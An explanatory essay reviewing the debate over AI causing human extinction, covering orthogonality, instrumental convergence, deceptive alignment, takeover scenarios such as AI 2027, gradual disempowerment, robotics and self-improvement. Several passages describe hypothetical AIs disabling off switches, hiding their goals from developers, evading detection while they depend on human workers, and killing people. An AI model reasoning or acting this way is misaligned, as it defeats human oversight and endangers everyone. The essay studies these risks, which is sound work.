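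The cube-maker comes from *Orthogonality*, another page on the book's website, where Yudkowsky and Soares defend the thesis in two steps. They first imagine a person who has to sell titanium cubes to feed a family. Greater intelligence would help this person make more cubes, and boredom would be no reason to stop. They then imagine a mind in which the same calculations about how to make cubes drive its actions directly, with no family to feed. Such a mind could know everything about human morality, and even get full marks in an ethics exam, but go on making cubes because that knowledge would not guide its actions.

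*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* disputes this, arguing that an agent far more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would work out that evolution is true, so it might also work out that some things are not worth doing. This would protect people only if there are facts about what is worth doing, and if any sufficiently intelligent mind that learned them would act on them. Philosophers have argued about both conditions for centuries. Even people who believe in moral facts could hesitate to risk everyone's life on a machine acting on them.

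The thesis is weaker than it sounds, though, because it concerns which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* points out that possible designs include nice AIs as well as makers of paper clips. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people move from this modest claim to a much bolder one, that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated in practice, so alignment is extremely unlikely. The objection is fair about people who cite the thesis as if it settled the matter. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that it does not address how easy or hard it is to create an AI with a particular goal.

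They argue separately that it is difficult to give an AI goals that include flourishing people, partly because it could end up with a vast number of different goals and few of them do. A process that doesn't select goals precisely will therefore almost certainly produce an AI without such goals.

Pope and Nora Belrose, another machine-learning researcher, criticized this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were mainly answering the related claim that most goals that would earn an AI high marks in training belong to AIs that only pretend to be aligned. They replied that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks cannot learn anything general. Suppose, for illustration, that a network learns the answers to 15 of 20 yes-or-no questions that follow a pattern. It could answer the other five in 2⁵ = 32 ways, only one of which is entirely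 right. If every way were equally likely, the network would get all five right about 3% of the time. Real networks often do far better on questions they have not seen, because they learn regular patterns more easily than irregular ones. Counting the bad possibilities is therefore weak evidence that a bad outcome is likely, unless each bad possibility is about as likely as each good one.

Evan Hubinger answered that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He thinks a proper count covers the algorithms a network might learn and gives simpler ones more weight. Such a count correctly predicts that networks will generalise, so their success is no evidence against it. It might still favour deceptive AIs if their algorithms are simple enough. Belrose and Pope have a good case against the crude count, but neither side has shown which goals are easy for gradient descent to find. Without that,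 the number of possible goals can't support near-certainty in either direction.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares further argue that getting an AI's values close to ours is not enough. An AI that behaves nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because many of its reasons for behaving nicely may disappear once it has more options. They also imagine an AI that shares every human value except the love of novelty, which might find the best possible day and repeat it for ever. They don't expect this to happen, since engineers who could get that close could probably get the last value right too, but they use it to illustrate how one missing value could ruin the outcome.

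One objection is that an AI that cared about people only slightly might still devote a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this phrase has many readings. An AI might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity, or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. These examples are less persuasive than they might have been ten years ago, because current chatbots usually understand what a person means by such a phrase. But an AI can understand a wish without caring about it, as with the cube-maker and its ethics exam, and Yudkowsky and Soares mainly doubt that it would care.

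They do not demand that anyone write out a perfect list of human values. In a footnote, they accept that humanity could one day learn to build an AI that reliably did what people meant, and that would not need a long list of separate human preferences in the right proportions. But they think building such an AI runs into all the other basic difficulties and is out of reach with present methods and in a race.

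Paul Christiano disagrees, and thinks an AI might have slight concern for people. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, a forum post, quotes his view that it is "pretty plausible that AI will be at least somewhat 'nice'", as people are somewhat nice to animals. Soares replies in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horses are still around, although they have lost their economic use, because some people like having them. He agrees that an AI that liked having people around would spare them in the same way, but says that making an AI care like that is a large part of the alignment problem, which nobody knows how to solve.

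This disagreement matters especially for extinction because keeping eight billion people alive would take a tiny share of the resources a superintelligence could control, so even a weak preference for their survival might be enough. Humanity could then permanently lose control of its future without dying. Christiano's 2023 estimates fit this view, since he thought a spoiled future was more than twice as likely as the death of most people.

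### Why a cube-maker would want power

The cube-maker doesn't value power for its own sake, but power would help it make cubes. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same is true of agents with very different goals, so they would seek the same means. Suppose the machine makes 1,000 cubes a day and its goal is to make as many as possible this year. On January 1 it calculates a 2% chance that its operators will permanently switch it off that night. It can keep working, or it can spend the day disabling the switch and make no cubes until January 2.

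- If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 1,000 + 0.98 × 364,000 = 357,720 cubes.
- If it disables the switch, it can expect 364,000 cubes.

It disables the switch because it makes more cubes if it stays on, not because it has a survival instinct or fears being off. The same reasoning favours getting more titanium and more computers, and stopping people from building a rival machine that might use the titanium for something else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to reason like this about people in general, without malice. Similarly, most people who clear the forests where orangutans live want the land and bear the animals no ill will.

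The example depends on the machine's goal, however. If the goal were only to make 1,000 cubes on January 1, being switched off from that night on would not interfere with it. A limited goal gives the machine much less reason to seek power. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Instrumental Convergence* that a superintelligence grown by present methods would have a great many strange preferences, and that it would have reason to seek power if even one of them could always be satisfied further with more resources.

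The chance of failure matters too. If the operators might catch the machine at the switch and turn it off at once, with probability f, it gains from the attempt only when

(1 − f) × 364,000 > 357,720

which requires f to be below about 1.7%. A clumsy machine would leave the switch alone, and a highly capable one with the same goal would disable it.

LeCun objects that people got their drive to dominate from evolution, and machines need not have one. *The Selfish Machine* explains that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive, so even alien life would plausibly be selfish and hungry for power, and that optimists argue AI differs in this respect. LeCun is probably right that machines will not inherit such a drive. But his objection misses instrumental convergence, because the cube-maker disables its switch without any drive to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this reply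 to LeCun in a public Facebook exchange in 2019, pointing out that a robot told to fetch the coffee can't do so if it is dead.

LeCun's answer to Russell was better than his original objection. He said people would have to be extremely stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards. The dispute is then about whether developers know how to build those safeguards. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent mathematical description of an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to get itself shut down. He compares the task to training a system that has mastered arithmetic to believe, as a special exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. One small institute's failure does not prove that the task is impossible, but LeCun has not shown how to do it for a superintelligence either.

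Philosophers have raised more technical doubts. Thorstad points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that Bostrom's definition joins two claims: that certain means, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad is right to separate these claims, because an agent won't always pursue means that would help it. With a 50% chance of getting caught, the cube-maker would still make more cubes if the switch were gone, but it wouldn't touch the switch.

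In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines an agent with randomly selected desires and asks what rationality alone would incline it to do. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that keep more options open. He finds no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. Gallow thinks his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's conclusion that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating superintelligence.

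To illustrate the bias towards options, suppose that an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a single outcome, and the other lets the agent choose among three different outcomes. If the agent is equally likely to prefer any of the four, it will choose the second door 75% of the time. Being switched off is like the door with a single outcome, so this supports Bostrom. But if chance decides which of the three outcomes the agent gets, the second door loses its advantage, because the agent can expect only an average of the three. Real bids for power offer many options but are also very uncertain. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case.

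Critics in that discussion thought Gallow had chosen the wrong desires. They could say that an AI trained to run factories will want things to happen in the world, and that resources help with most of those things. Gallow asked them what probabilities they would assign to different desires instead. This was a good challenge, because "almost any goal" means little until somebody specifies how to count goals. But the critics are right about the AIs that companies are likely to build, since developers choose tasks for commercial reasons, not at random.

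*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes an intermediate view. Its formal analysis concludes that there is some truth in instrumental convergence, but that the thesis may have limited use for prediction, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its goals. The thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This helps Yudkowsky and Soares, who have such an agent in mind, but it also makes the claim that a superintelligence would seek power depend partly on the claim that it would succeed. A reader who doubts that an AI could defeat humanity should therefore also be less sure that it would try.

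### Winning, and having only one chance

Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim that a superintelligence would win by comparing it to Stockfish, a chess program. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a human player, even without being able to predict its moves. The comparison assumes that intelligence is as decisive in the physical world as it is in chess.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that most of the danger comes from having only one attempt. He thinks alignment is possible, and writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future. Scientists normally reach such knowledge by making mistakes and trying again, but a big mistake with a system able to kill everyone would leave nobody to try again. Developers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, but those mistakes may not reveal the worst problems.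 The cube-maker, for example, leaves its switch alone as long as it estimates the chance of getting caught at above 1.7%. Its operators could watch it for years, conclude that it was safe and then give it a better computer.

LeCun expects developers to find and correct problems as they go. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compares LeCun's argument with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. LeCun argues that breakthroughs will spread quickly, so nobody will keep a decisive lead, and that people will have AI assistants to protect them from hostile AI, much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual-motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever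 written to run without a single fault for a century or more.

According to Koçak and colleagues, LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the present state of AI, and both find extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will gain new abilities and whether people can recover from failures. The researchers' method requires guessing at premises that speakers left out, and it does not test whether any premise is true. But the result suggests that their dispute is more about predictions, which evidence could in principle settle, than about values.

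Yudkowsky's answer to LeCun's assistants is that twenty superintelligences with different goals would find it natural to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. This objection holds only if the assistants are themselves misaligned. Aligned assistants might work as LeCun intends, so his defence depends on developers first solving at least part of the alignment problem.

### "Almost any goal" or "many goals"

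The conclusion that everyone will die needs every step in a strong form. Weaker steps would still support a serious risk.

| Step | To conclude that everyone almost certainly dies | To conclude that the risk is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Present methods almost never produce the intended goals | They sometimes fail, and tests miss some of the failures |
| Resulting goals | Almost all leave no room for people | A fair share leave no room for people |
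| Power | Almost any goal favours taking control | The goals of useful, long-running agents often favour it |
| Conflict | Humanity always loses | Humanity might well lose |
| One attempt | Earlier mistakes teach too little to prevent the fatal one | Some dangerous faults appear only in the strongest systems |

The weaker claim about power is also the better supported one. Nobody knows how to count all possible goals, but companies want agents that can run a project for months, earn money and carry on when something gets in the way. Money, access to computers and staying switched on would all help such an agent reach its goals. Gallow's objection to random desires and Belrose and Pope's objection to counting don't apply to this claim. LeCun's point about safeguards is relevant, because a company could want a persistent agent and still manage to limit it.

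The argument's overall probability depends heavily on how likely each step is. Suppose somebody builds superintelligence, and each of the five steps in the table has the same probability, given the earlier ones. If that probability is 99%, the chance that all five hold is about 95%. It falls to 33% at 80% each and to 8% at 60% each. A person could therefore think every step more likely than not and still arrive at a far lower probability than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

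Yudkowsky calls this way of reaching low estimates the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people who break a prediction into many steps tend to give each step too low a probability because they don't really imagine that the earlier steps have turned out true. He says they also forget that the same outcome could happen in another way. Both points are fair. An AI that had already deceived its testers, for instance, would be more likely than average to seek power. The calculation is most useful for finding out which step a reader's own estimate depends on.

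### Why other worried researchers give lower odds

Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, if it could carry out some task that prevented others from building a worse one. He doesn't think developers are on course to manage even that. He also thinks that anybody who could bring the chance of killing everyone clearly below certainty could probably bring it under 5% with slightly more effort. On this view, an estimate of 20% or 40% would mostly reflect uncertainty about whether anyone has found a method that works.

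Hubinger and Christiano accept much of the argument's structure. Hubinger did research at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, and he was the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which explained in technical terms how a model could come to pursue something other than what its training rewards. He puts the chance that everyone dies within a decade at more than 10%. That figure isn't directly comparable with Yudkowsky's near-certainty, because it has a deadline and doesn't assume that anyone builds superintelligence. If Hubinger thought there was an even chance of superintelligence within the decade, and saw no other route to extinction, an overall risk of 10% would imply a 20% risk once somebody had built it. His view could be close to Yudkowsky's only if he thought superintelligence was very unlikely within the decade, or if by "above 10%" he meant far above.

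Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* within weeks, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that AI systems might deceive people and take control, and that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thought Yudkowsky kept confusing the need to succeed on that first try with a different claim, that nobody can learn anything useful about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expected researchers to produce and study many of the dangerous behaviours in weaker systems. He also expected AI to become good enough to help with alignment research well before it could overpower humanity.

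Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this. He wrote that researchers can provoke a problem early only if they have correctly foreseen it, and that a repair that works on a weak system may fail in a strong one. Neither man can prove his case in advance. Christiano's position, though still alarming, is easier to defend because it requires only that enough of the lessons carry over, while near-certainty of disaster requires that they almost always carry over too badly to prevent it.

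The two camps also differ over how to talk to the public. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, moderates think a cautious message keeps them on speaking terms with companies and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful wording and might act on a clear warning. The reviewer believes both sides are sincere, and notes that each also thinks its own message is better publicity.

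## Could AI come to do without people?

An AI that killed everyone today would not last long. Coal and gas plants would run out of fuel, nuclear reactors would shut down, and most data centres would lose power within days or weeks. Instrumental convergence implies that an AI with almost any goal has reason to keep running, and therefore to keep people alive for as long as it depends on them. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how AI would stop needing people.

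Writers on the subject describe two main ways AI could come to do without people. In the sudden one, AI takes control first and replaces its human workers with robots later. In the gradual one, people hand over their work and decisions to AI until companies and governments can run without people.

### What AI needs from people

Advanced chips are probably the hardest thing to make without people. TSMC makes most of them, mainly in Taiwan, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands sells and that each have more than 100,000 parts. The plants also need very pure chemicals, a steady supply of electricity and water, and engineers who notice when something goes slightly wrong. Miners have to dig up the raw materials, and ships' crews and lorry drivers have to move them.

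Data centres need constant repair. While training its Llama 3 model in 2024, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of about 16,000 processors, or about one every three hours. Faulty hardware caused most of them. Technicians fix such faults partly by reaching into cramped spaces and plugging in cables. According to Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works*, a 2026 assessment of what robots can do, no robot had yet tried to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer. One of Google DeepMind's robots has plugged cables into a computer's front panel, and the Chinese battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids attach connectors to battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, but those sockets are much easier to reach.

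No major legal system lets an AI own property or sign a contract in its own name, so it also needs people or companies to hold money and buy things for it, unless it steals somebody's identity.

Hardware wears out slowly enough, however, to give an AI some time. Suppose that 5% of its processors failed each year and nobody replaced them. After ten years about 60% (0.95¹⁰) would still work, if they had electricity. On the day people died, an AI would therefore need only a secure power supply and enough robots to build the rest of a robot economy before its chips ran out. Nobody knows how small that starting set could be. The chip industry's thousands of specialised suppliers suggest that it is large, but an AI that only had to maintain itself could do without farms, hospitals and shops.

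### Robots in 2026

Robots already get around well enough to deliver food in several cities and carry goods through warehouses. Handling objects is harder, and Epoch AI found that most such work was still confined to the laboratory, apart from simple tasks in controlled places. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks goods of many shapes at close to human speed, but it works in an area without people and calls for human help with difficult items. In an hour of unedited video, a humanoid from the company Figure sorted parcels with about 95% accuracy, at roughly a quarter of an average worker's speed. A robot at Berkeley can hold the planks of a simple IKEA shelf in position, but a person puts in all the screws.

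Epoch AI sees the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to cope with objects and places that were not in the training. Engineers can design a factory around its robots, but they can't do the same for a construction site, and breakdowns are hard to plan for anywhere. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) likewise ties the speed of progress to good training data, and a robot needs an immense amount of it to learn each new task safely. Still, the review notes that robots already lay bricks, frame houses, clean solar panels and help to maintain wind turbines.

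Funding and political support for robotics are growing. American companies installed 38,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to a preliminary count by the International Federation of Robotics, and China has put robotics at the centre of its new five-year plan. In July 2026, 112 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. Such a robot would help solve the transfer problem, although it might still not do the tasks it learned reliably.

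Even if robots could suddenly do most manual work, factories would take years to make enough of them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. The scarcest component is the precision reducer, a gearbox that lets a small motor lift a heavy limb. Existing production would support about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducer production should be much easier to expand than chip production, because reducers need only micrometre rather than nanometre accuracy and don't require clean rooms. New robot factories take at best six to nine months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries.

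Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027. They think annual production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. To make 10 million a year, companies would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's largest, with some 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

As a rough calculation, suppose a robot can do any manual job at a quarter of human speed but works 20 hours a day, against a person's eight. It does the work of 0.625 people (20 ÷ 8 × ¼), so ten million robots would replace about six million of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. If an AI needed the equivalent of 50 million workers to sustain itself (an invented figure), it would need 80 million robots. Building them would take eight years at ten million a year, or a little over three years if robots helped to build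 more robots and output doubled annually.

Expert forecasts of human-level AI don't establish when AI might be able to do without people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI by 2050, assuming it arrives this century, but the definition of AGI covers only non-physical work. The Institute's "rapid progress" scenario for 2030 is a better guide because it also includes AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at physical tasks, as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains. On average, experts on the panel expected about 23% of its members to say in 2030 that this scenario best described events. The Institute first presented that figure as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the description in *Introducing LEAP*. The figure suggests that the panel thought capable robots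 by 2030 were a serious possibility but did not expect them.

### The sudden route

The best-known version of the sudden route is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent while hiding that they don't share their developers' aims. Officials come to rely on the systems' advice. The United States and China each fear falling behind, so both set up special economic zones where AI can build factories and robots with little regulation. Factories designed by AI and run by robots appear as early as 2028, according to the summary in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025). By 2030 robots have filled the zones and need the land where people live. The AI then kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after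 the survivors.

In this story people build the first robots willingly, because the robots make them richer, so the AI has to deceive them only about its goals. An AI without a government's backing might hire workers through a front company, and people who each made one component would not need to know what it was for. Coercion looks harder, because an AI that threatened to cut off the electricity would reveal itself as an enemy, and its workers could easily sabotage a chip plant, where a little contamination ruins the product.

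The sudden route works only if the AI avoids detection, or at least shutdown, for as long as it needs human workers. Denain and Rivière's estimates suggest that it would need them for years, but the estimates assume ordinary human managers and mostly leave out robots that build robots. *AI 2027* assumes a superintelligence in charge of the whole effort, which might avoid many of the delays. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also from the AI Futures Project, concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, where somebody has to build robots and refit factories, but expects AI to help overcome them with technical ideas and paperwork.

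An AI could take control even if robotics advances slowly, but it would then have a reason to keep people alive, so slow robotics lowers the risk of extinction more than the risk of losing control. It also gives people more time to respond. Governments could limit how many robots any one AI system directs, require off switches that cannot be reached over a network, and keep human staff in chip plants and power stations even after machines could replace them. *AI 2027* has a second ending in which the leading developer finds evidence of misalignment, slows down, moves to a more transparent design and keeps control. All these measures require people to distrust a system that may have been useful to them for years, and to pay for precautions that a rival country might skip.

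### The gradual route

The gradual route doesn't require any AI to deceive people or seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they can't function without people. In their example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because customers have money, and most customers earn that money by doing useful work. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

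Suppose AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most of this work. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that lets AI decide. Students stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which leaves employers even more reliant on AI. Wages may rise at first, because people are still essential for the remaining tasks, and then collapse before the last task is automated. Once most people have little to spend, companies have less reason to make what those people need.

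Governments would also need their citizens less. A state funded by taxes on wages needs an educated, reasonably cooperative population, but one funded by taxes on AI companies does not. Kulveit and colleagues compare the second kind to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Even a dictator now needs soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines did their jobs, that check would disappear. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI to draft laws and explain them.

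Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that badly harmed its followers used to weaken the communities that spread it, so it tended to die out. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what people read, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state made up for lost wages by sharing out the profits from AI, people might still be vulnerable, because they would depend on the state for their income just as it was ceasing to depend on them for taxes. They distinguish a milder outcome, in which people are comfortable but have little influence, from a severe one in which they can't obtain necessities. The milder outcome could still be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent. Extinction requires the severe outcome, which they call plausible but not certain.

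This route requires AI to replace people in nearly every important role, including physical ones, and people to lose their influence once they are no longer useful. The second condition is open to doubt. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote and receive a large share of public spending. They do, however, live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. Norway is one of the world's most stable democracies despite its great oil wealth, but it was a democracy before it found oil. These examples suggest that good institutions can outlast the dependence on people that helped to create them, if they are in place beforehand. They can't show what would happen if almost everyone were economically unnecessary.

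*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind and points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stopped when AI could do 80% of tasks, workers who do the other 20% could still go on strike. The scenario is therefore less gradual than it sounds, since people may lose most of their influence near the end.

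The gradual route could be stopped at many points, and some of the warning signs would be public. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, preventing AI from gaining too much influence, strengthening human control of institutions, and studying how to align whole societies as well as single systems. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler route, in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford to survive. It places most of the remedy after deployment, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Any remedy has to work even though each step towards dependence on AI makes somebody better off.

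### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Economists have a well-known reason to expect people to keep earning, called the principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, provided that each concentrates on the work for which it gives up the least other work. For example, if robots and people can both make designs and clean rooms, both can gain by dividing the work this way, even if robots are better at both tasks.

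| | Designs per hour | Rooms per hour | Designs given up per room |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot** | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| **Person** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

There is still work for the person even though the robot is better at both jobs, because the person gives up far fewer designs to clean a room. If they trade at five designs a room, the person gets five designs for an hour's cleaning and could have made only one in that time. The robot's owner gives five designs for a clean room and would have lost ten if the robot had cleaned it.

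That work may not pay enough to live on. Suppose companies can rent any number of robots for $2 an hour, and a robot can clean a room for 20 cents. Nobody will then pay a person more than 20 cents a room. At one room an hour, the person earns at most $2 in a ten-hour day. If food and shelter cost $5 a day, the person cannot survive on this, even though cleaning still pays ten times as much as making designs at 2 cents each.

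But if robots are scarce and rent for $100 an hour, a person can charge up to $10 a room and earn $100 a day. Comparative advantage therefore supports a good wage only while companies cannot cheaply make more AI and robots. A shortage of chips or reducers would protect wages while it lasted.

The cost of living can also change. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that the $5 in the example might become $10 even while entertainment became almost free. Horses could still pull carts after tractors and lorries arrived, but American farmers kept far fewer of them once the animals' work was worth less than their upkeep. Unlike horses, people can own shares, land and houses, and can vote themselves an income, so they may not need wages at all.

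But both ownership and trade depend on the stronger side respecting people's property. A superintelligence that could take a farm by force would weigh the value of the land against the few cents an hour it gained by trading with the farmer. The economic argument assumes that somebody enforces the rules, and in the sudden route the AI would be the enforcer.

### Why harm people it didn't need?

An AI might attack people because they could switch it off or build a rival. This motive is strongest early on, when people still run the power stations and armies, but the AI also needs them most then. Once robots have replaced everybody, people are much less of a threat. The most dangerous period is in between, when an AI could survive without people but they could still stop it.

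Competition for land and energy would get worse with time. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth receives about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight. If a robot economy started at humanity's present level and doubled its energy use every year, after just over 13 years it would need as much power as all that sunlight provides. Nobody knows whether an economy could grow that fast, but even one that doubled its use every five years would reach that point within a human lifetime.

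Side effects could kill people sooner. If the energy came from nuclear power, between six and seven doublings would release waste heat equal to about 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That would warm the planet nearly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Rose Hadshar summarised the arguments in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks. She reports that some forecasters instead imagined an AI that cooled the Earth to suit its machines, while others thought that AI systems might fight one another for resources and kill people in the process.

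Waste heat would harm people whether or not anybody meant it to, which weakens the objection from some forecasters in the tournament that AI would have no ill intent. A better objection was that AI might look for resources in space. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI could leave the planet alone and lose almost nothing in the long term. But it would have to build its first rockets and factories from materials on Earth, and it might have no reason to stop using the planet once it was established elsewhere. In that case, the slight concern for people that Christiano thinks plausible could be enough to save them.

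Forecasters also doubted that an AI would go to the trouble of killing everyone, because the logistics would be extremely difficult and millions of people live in very remote places. Those who disagreed listed biological weapons, nuclear weapons, nanobots and attacks on supply chains as possible methods. Most of these would leave some survivors. An attack on supply chains could starve a city but would do much less to a village that grows its own food, and a disease might never reach an isolated island. Killing most people is therefore much easier than killing everyone. The tournament's superforecasters seem to have agreed, since their median estimate for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was over five times their estimate for extinction. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

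The cost of killing the last survivors would not by itself stop an AI that had already won. If ten million people survived in remote places and finding and killing each one cost $100,000, the total would be $1 trillion, less than 1% of what the world economy now produces in a year. An AI that still saw them as a threat might pay that. An AI that was indifferent to them would have no reason to, and their lives would then depend on whether its industry left them air, water and a climate in which they could grow food.

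## Are the premises speculative?

Critics often call the extinction argument speculative. They may mean that a premise is untested, because nobody has yet made the observation that would settle it; untestable, because no observation could settle it; or improbable, because the evidence makes it unlikely. Critics sometimes show that a premise is untested and then treat it as improbable, but an untested claim can still be probable. In 1960, nobody had tested the claim that people could walk on the Moon, but engineers had good reasons to believe it.

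Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" to mean something close to "untested". In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they call a risk speculative when the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment speculative, but not nuclear war, because more observation is unlikely to reveal whether a nuclear war will happen. The AI Futures Project replies that nobody has an objective probability for nuclear war either. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more.

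The asteroid also shows that a speculative risk can deserve attention, since astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by measuring again. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, because they want reducing uncertainty to be a leading goal of policy.

Some premises of the extinction argument are easier to test than others. Nobody has tested whether people can build superintelligence. The claim that AI will speed up its own development is partly tested, because developers already use AI in their research. The claim that humanity gets only one attempt is almost impossible to test, because confirming it would require human extinction.

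### Rapid self-improvement

The argument requires somebody to build superintelligence, but not at any particular speed. Speed still matters, because developers who move gradually to stronger systems get more chances to find their mistakes. In the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described, they would get very few.

Thorstad (2024) disputes this fast version in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and questions only the growth that is supposed to follow. An AI whose intelligence doubled every two years would need 20 years to become a thousand times more intelligent. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. This is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Such growth has tended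 not to last. World population, now a little over eight billion, was growing this way in 1960, when a famous model predicted that it would become infinite in 2026.

Thorstad expects AI research to slow down because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars that companies spent on research, after adjustment for inflation. By the 2000s the figure was below one. Chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their chips between 1971 and 2014, but only by spending far more on research, which became eighteen times less productive. AI researchers would meet the same difficulty, because the problem itself gets harder, whoever works on it.

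This is a sound objection to simply projecting present growth forward, but it doesn't prove that progress will slow, because the AIs doing the research would be improving too. Imagine that each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, and that each new generation takes 1.5 times as much research to build. If the first takes 12 months, the next ones take 9, 6.75 and about 5 months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. If each generation instead takes three times as much research as the last, the intervals grow to 18, 27 and about 40 months. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up in the first because research speed grows faster than the amount of research needed.

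*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies another obstacle to infinite growth. The growth curve can become vertical only if the time for one trip round the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. That seems unlikely when somebody has to run experiments and train each new model. But growth could still be extremely fast. If one trip in the example could never take less than a month, research speed would eventually double every month, or rise more than 4,000-fold in a year. So even if Thorstad is right that there will be no singularity, people may not be much safer.

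Bottlenecks are a more serious obstacle. Thorstad points out, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, that if a tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole process can never go more than ten times faster. Anthropic's measurements in 2026 fit this. The company reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, but it found no sustained twofold acceleration. Even if that 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times faster (1 ÷ 0.74).

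The same arithmetic makes the lack of acceleration weak evidence about the future. Automating half the work can at most double the speed. Automating 90% can increase it at most tenfold, and 99% a hundredfold, so most of the effect would come near the end. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact share may be unreliable, and nobody knows whether the last tenth can be automated. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, a September paper by more than 20 researchers says that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That would leave fewer bottlenecks, but extrapolation can fail badly, as it did when it produced a forecast of an infinite world population.

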